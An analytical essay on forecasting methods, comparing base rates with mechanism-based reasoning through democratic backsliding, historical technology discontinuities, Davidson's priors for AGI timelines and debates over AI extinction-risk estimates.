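Some political scientists think the main lesson of recent decades is to trust base rates more. In Democracy Paradox's *Jason Brownlee Believes We Underestimate Democratic Resilience* (2022), the interviewer cites a finding from Brownlee's work with Kenny Miao that Freedom House counted 116 electoral democracies at the start of the 2010s and 115 at the end. Someone who had read only the warnings of those years would have expected a much bigger fall. Brownlee and Miao also point out in *A Quiet Consensus* that chasing "authoritarian ghosts" takes time away from democracies in real danger.

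Like Treisman, *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* argues that the breakdowns that did happen should not have surprised anyone, given how unfavourable conditions were in new democracies such as Mali and Nicaragua. People who apply the same approach to AI start from how rarely any technology has transformed society within a few years, and ask for strong evidence before accepting that AI will do so.

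Mounk (2022), in *The Danger Is Real*, objects that Brownlee and Miao were premature to classify Hungary as "survival preceded by backsliding". Their label looks better now that Hungarians have voted Orbán out. But a net count of democracies or survivals omits much of what happened in Hungary during his sixteen years in power, and a forecaster in 2010 who relied on the country's wealth would have missed it.

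In 2010 Hungary was a fairly rich European democracy, and such democracies rarely fail. It was also one of a much smaller group of countries where one political alliance could rewrite the constitution alone. The smaller group was more informative, but only someone who understood how erosion works would have chosen it as the reference class. This is the best argument for modelling mechanisms instead of relying on base rates. A forecaster using this approach would have asked what Fidesz could do without other parties' votes, whether Orbán wanted to do it, and who could stop him.

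For AI, the corresponding questions are how fast computing power is growing, how much AI speeds up AI research, and whether that speed-up leads to further speed-ups. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes this kind of argument against the claims that AI progress has strict speed limits and that advanced AI would spread slowly.

A forecast based on a persuasive mechanism can still be badly wrong. Huntington's forecast for Eastern Europe relied on such a mechanism, as did the AI Futures Project's models, which assigned a low probability to the speed-up in AI progress that the group later estimated.

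### How often technologies jump

Transformative AI has no past cases to study, but we can count how often other technologies have advanced suddenly. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports a search by the research group AI Impacts for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the height of the tallest structure. Ten events clearly met the threshold for a large jump, which was more progress at once than another century of the old trend would have brought. Nuclear weapons were one of the most extreme. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as effective as TNT to twice as effective, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT.

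A large jump appeared in 32% of the trends, and such jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. The 32% is at best an upper limit for technology in general, since people had suggested many of the trends because they suspected a jump.

Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid that bias by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Twelve of them (24%) seemed to have had a big jump. Sempere guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, then raised the estimate for AI to a 30% chance of ever having such a jump and, if it does have one, a chance of about 2% a year. Multiplying the two gives about 0.6% a year. Sempere says the adjustment for AI was not principled.

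These are rates of jumps in a trend, not rates of transformation. AI Impacts found no substantial jump in either of the AI trends it examined, chess and image recognition, and AI could transform the economy through steady growth. Smooth growth can still shock people who aren't watching it. A commenter on Sempere's essay asks whether progress in large ships was "continuous" from the perspective of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs.

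AI Impacts' individual cases seem more useful than its averages. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the time needed to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace argues that someone could have predicted this. A missile that flies unpowered most of the way must reach thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, and rockets were gaining speed faster than planes. The travel time was therefore bound to fall sharply once rockets had the range.

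Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, show the risk of trusting theory too much. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 researchers found it in a new material at more than 90 kelvin.

### A prior for something that has never happened

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tries to derive a starting probability for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from very little information. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In the thought experiment, someone goes into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and hears once a year how much effort is going into AI and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will arrive by 2036.

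The standard starting point is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials and we know nothing else, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it happens in the next trial. Counting each year as a trial, 64 years without AGI give a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and 20% for the 16 years to the end of 2036.

The trouble is that the same rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research, which is absurd. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance. If it is 1/*X*, the chance after *n* failures becomes, in the simplest version:

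chance in the next year = 1/(*X* + *n*)

With *X* = 300, this is 1 in 364 after 64 years, which adds up to about 4% by 2036. Davidson chooses *X* by considering classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and settles on a range from 100 to 1,000.

A trial can be a year, or it can be a fixed percentage increase in total research done or in the computing power used to train the largest systems. Research and computing power were both growing quickly, so the years to 2036 contain many more of these trials and the probability rises.

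| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

(Probability of AGI by the end of 2036, as estimated in 2021.)

Davidson combines several versions, allows some chance that AGI is impossible, and reaches a central estimate of 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

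A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, which explains the method, objects that AI research never had a clear-cut "first trial", so a probability based on one is "useless". Davidson answers that the trials are not meant literally, because the same numbers can be read as a spread of guesses about how much total effort AGI requires. That seems a fair defence of the mathematics, but the inputs remain a matter of judgement, as Davidson admits.

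The estimate also deliberately ignores everything AI systems can do, so it needs updating. Spread evenly over 16 years, 8% is about 0.5% a year. The AI Futures Project's range for AI that outperforms top experts before 2028 is centred on 50%. To get from 0.5% to 50%, the evidence since 2021 would have to be about 190 times as likely if such AI arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't. Five independent signs, each three times as likely if the AI arrives as if it doesn't, would be more than enough (3⁵ = 243). But most of the signs come from the same improvement in language models, so they amount to fewer than five independent ones.

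### Using two models at once

A forecaster who can't choose between a base rate and a mechanism can give some weight to each. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose we give 90% weight to a model in which transformative AI has a 0.2% chance of arriving in any year, because such changes have been rare. We give the other 10% to a model in which the yearly chance is 10%, because AI has started to speed up its own development. The overall chance for the next year is:

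0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 10% = 0.18% + 1% = 1.18%

The fast model has a tenth of the weight but accounts for 85% of the total. Halving the slow model's 0.2% would lower the total by less than 0.1 percentage points, while doubling the fast model's weight would raise it to 2.2%. Assessing how plausible the fast model is would therefore be more useful than refining the base rate.

Suppose we see a sign that is five times as likely under the fast model as under the slow one. The weights move from 90:10 to 90:50, so the fast model's weight rises to about 36% and the yearly chance of the event to 3.7%. Years without the event lower both numbers. The chance of ten such years in a row is 98% under the slow model and 35% under the fast one, so if we saw them instead of the sign, the fast model's weight would fall to about 4% and the yearly chance to 0.6%.

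A total of 1.18% does not correspond to moderately fast change. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about their own view and that of *AI 2027*. They think a compromise between the two may be incoherent because they rest on such different ideas of how technology affects society. They expect that if their own view is wrong, it will be entirely wrong.

People with such different models can also disagree about which signs are informative. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), who had largely confirmed METR's findings, argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are updating on them too quickly. The report concerns the automation of AI research. Many sceptics doubt a later step, from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every other field, because that step may require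 data that is slow to collect. If the reported speed-up is about as likely under the sceptics' model as under the fast one, it should hardly change the weight given to each model.

### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate.

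Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past cases don't help in forecasting extinction by AI, because nothing like it has happened. They quote Tetlock's reply that even apparently unique events belong to wider classes. Greece leaving the euro, for example, would have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for geopolitics but think extinction by AI is much less like any past event.

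Forecasters can't rely on theory either. Physicists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' upper-quartile estimate for 2100 was 12%, at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate. Governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think such guesses provide one.

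They also argue that track records can't settle whom to trust. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never forecasts below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to expose the second forecaster's error with the Brier score, but this assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would mostly cancel out and roughly 80,000 would be enough. The two would differ on only about 800 of those, the ones about events with a true chance below 1%. Regime forecasters could collect 800 such forecasts within a decade or so by covering every country each year, although the countries' fates aren't independent, whereas nobody can do the same for transformative AI.

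Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against extinction forecasts does not extend to forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record on them. The arrival of transformative AI falls somewhere between the two, since its early stages can be measured but the event itself has no precedent.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further, calling claims that AI is likely to become smarter than us by 2030 "completely baseless". Hattiangadi argues that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would need to perform to build a smarter one. Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that this reasoning would rule out nearly any forecast of an invention that nobody yet knows how to make.

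The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor seems to be a reader's comment on their essay, which points out that uncertainty applies to their own position too. Their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and it is harder to check because they attach no number to it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they again give no probabilities but do make predictions meant to test their view. One is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. In the tournaments described earlier, AI teams had only matched professionals, so the forecasting prediction still holds, but narrowly.

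Unreliable estimates can still be useful when a decision doesn't depend on which of them is right. The tournament's median estimates of extinction risk were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI specialists. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would entirely prevent the loss from extinction. If that loss is 1,000 units, the precaution is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, so both groups should support it. If the loss is 10 units, both should oppose it. The choice depends on whose estimate we believe only when the loss is in between, for example 100 units. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

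### Practices the record supports

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on what better forecasters do differently. The researchers gave AI systems 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025, and web pages archived when each question was written. The systems had to forecast as if the outcomes were still unknown, a method called pastcasting. The best ordinary system had a Brier score of 0.130 on the questions that all the main systems answered, and a more elaborate system that the researchers built scored 0.119.

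Forecasters should use several reference classes and ask what could make each one misleading. The average of four ordinary systems' forecasts scored 0.125, better than any of the four alone. In 38% of the elaborate system's explanations, the ways its forecast could be wrong were among the three most prominent features, compared with 10% for the best ordinary system, though the elaborate system's set format for explanations may account for some of the difference. The evidence from people is firmer. A randomised trial found that training in a set of habits that includes these two improved accuracy by 6–12%.

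Experienced human forecasters reviewed the best ordinary system's worst answers and found that it sometimes relied on a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind it. For example, Brazil's lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on a recycling and waste bill without holding one, so the system gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. It gave too little weight to Brazil's desire for an achievement to present at the UN climate summit it was about to host. The elaborate system took this into account and gave the bill a 70% chance. The bill passed in October.

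The ordinary system made the opposite mistake when a Nigerian lecturers' union threatened to strike. It did not discount the threat and gave a 72% probability of an indefinite strike. The elaborate system gave 30%, partly because negotiations were progressing, and no such strike took place.

It also helps to choose indicators in advance and write down what each would show. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They argue that AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities keep improving quickly, so a disappointing model is no evidence for their view. The choice of weights in the grading of *AI 2027* is another example. The evidence for this practice is mostly cases like these, where its absence caused confusion, rather than a test showing that it improves accuracy.

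Conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if something else happened first, can show where people disagree. Suppose two forecasters both give a 60% chance that AI will automate AI research by a certain date. One gives an 80% chance that, if it does, AI will soon outperform experts at everything else, and the other gives 10%. Their forecasts that both will happen are therefore 48% and 6%, but those figures alone don't show that they disagree only about the second step. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) similarly separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go.

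A conditional forecast can also specify what people do in response. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that we can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming nobody tries to deflect it, but that AI has no such baseline, because making a system controllable is part of making it useful. A forecaster can partly address this by giving separate probabilities with and without a particular policy. The record offers some support for this approach, since specialists on the Middle East foresaw the course of uprisings better than their start. However, Liptay and colleagues expect conditional questions to be significantly harder and left them for a later study.

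The evidence that resolution criteria need to be precise is much stronger. Liptay and colleagues began with 1,499 questions and discarded 82 for problems such as ambiguous wording. In the Nigerian case, a two-week strike had begun on 13 October, but the question counted only strikes that started on or after the 15th. Partway through its research, the ordinary system treated the answer as already yes, before it took the start date into account.

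A precise question can be less useful for policy, though. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the number but consider it nearly meaningless for policy, because the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. For transformative AI, asking several precise questions, for example about wages, economic growth and research output, would be better than relying on one definition.

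Finally, forecasters should publish scores for all their forecasts, alongside those of simple rules such as "no change" and "the trend continues". Bright Line Watch found its experts' bias by keeping and grading every forecast, but its correction has had disappointing results so far, which suggests that one round of scoring is not enough. Scores on short-range questions can reveal errors within a year or two, while there is time to change the method, though they may not show whose long-range views to trust.
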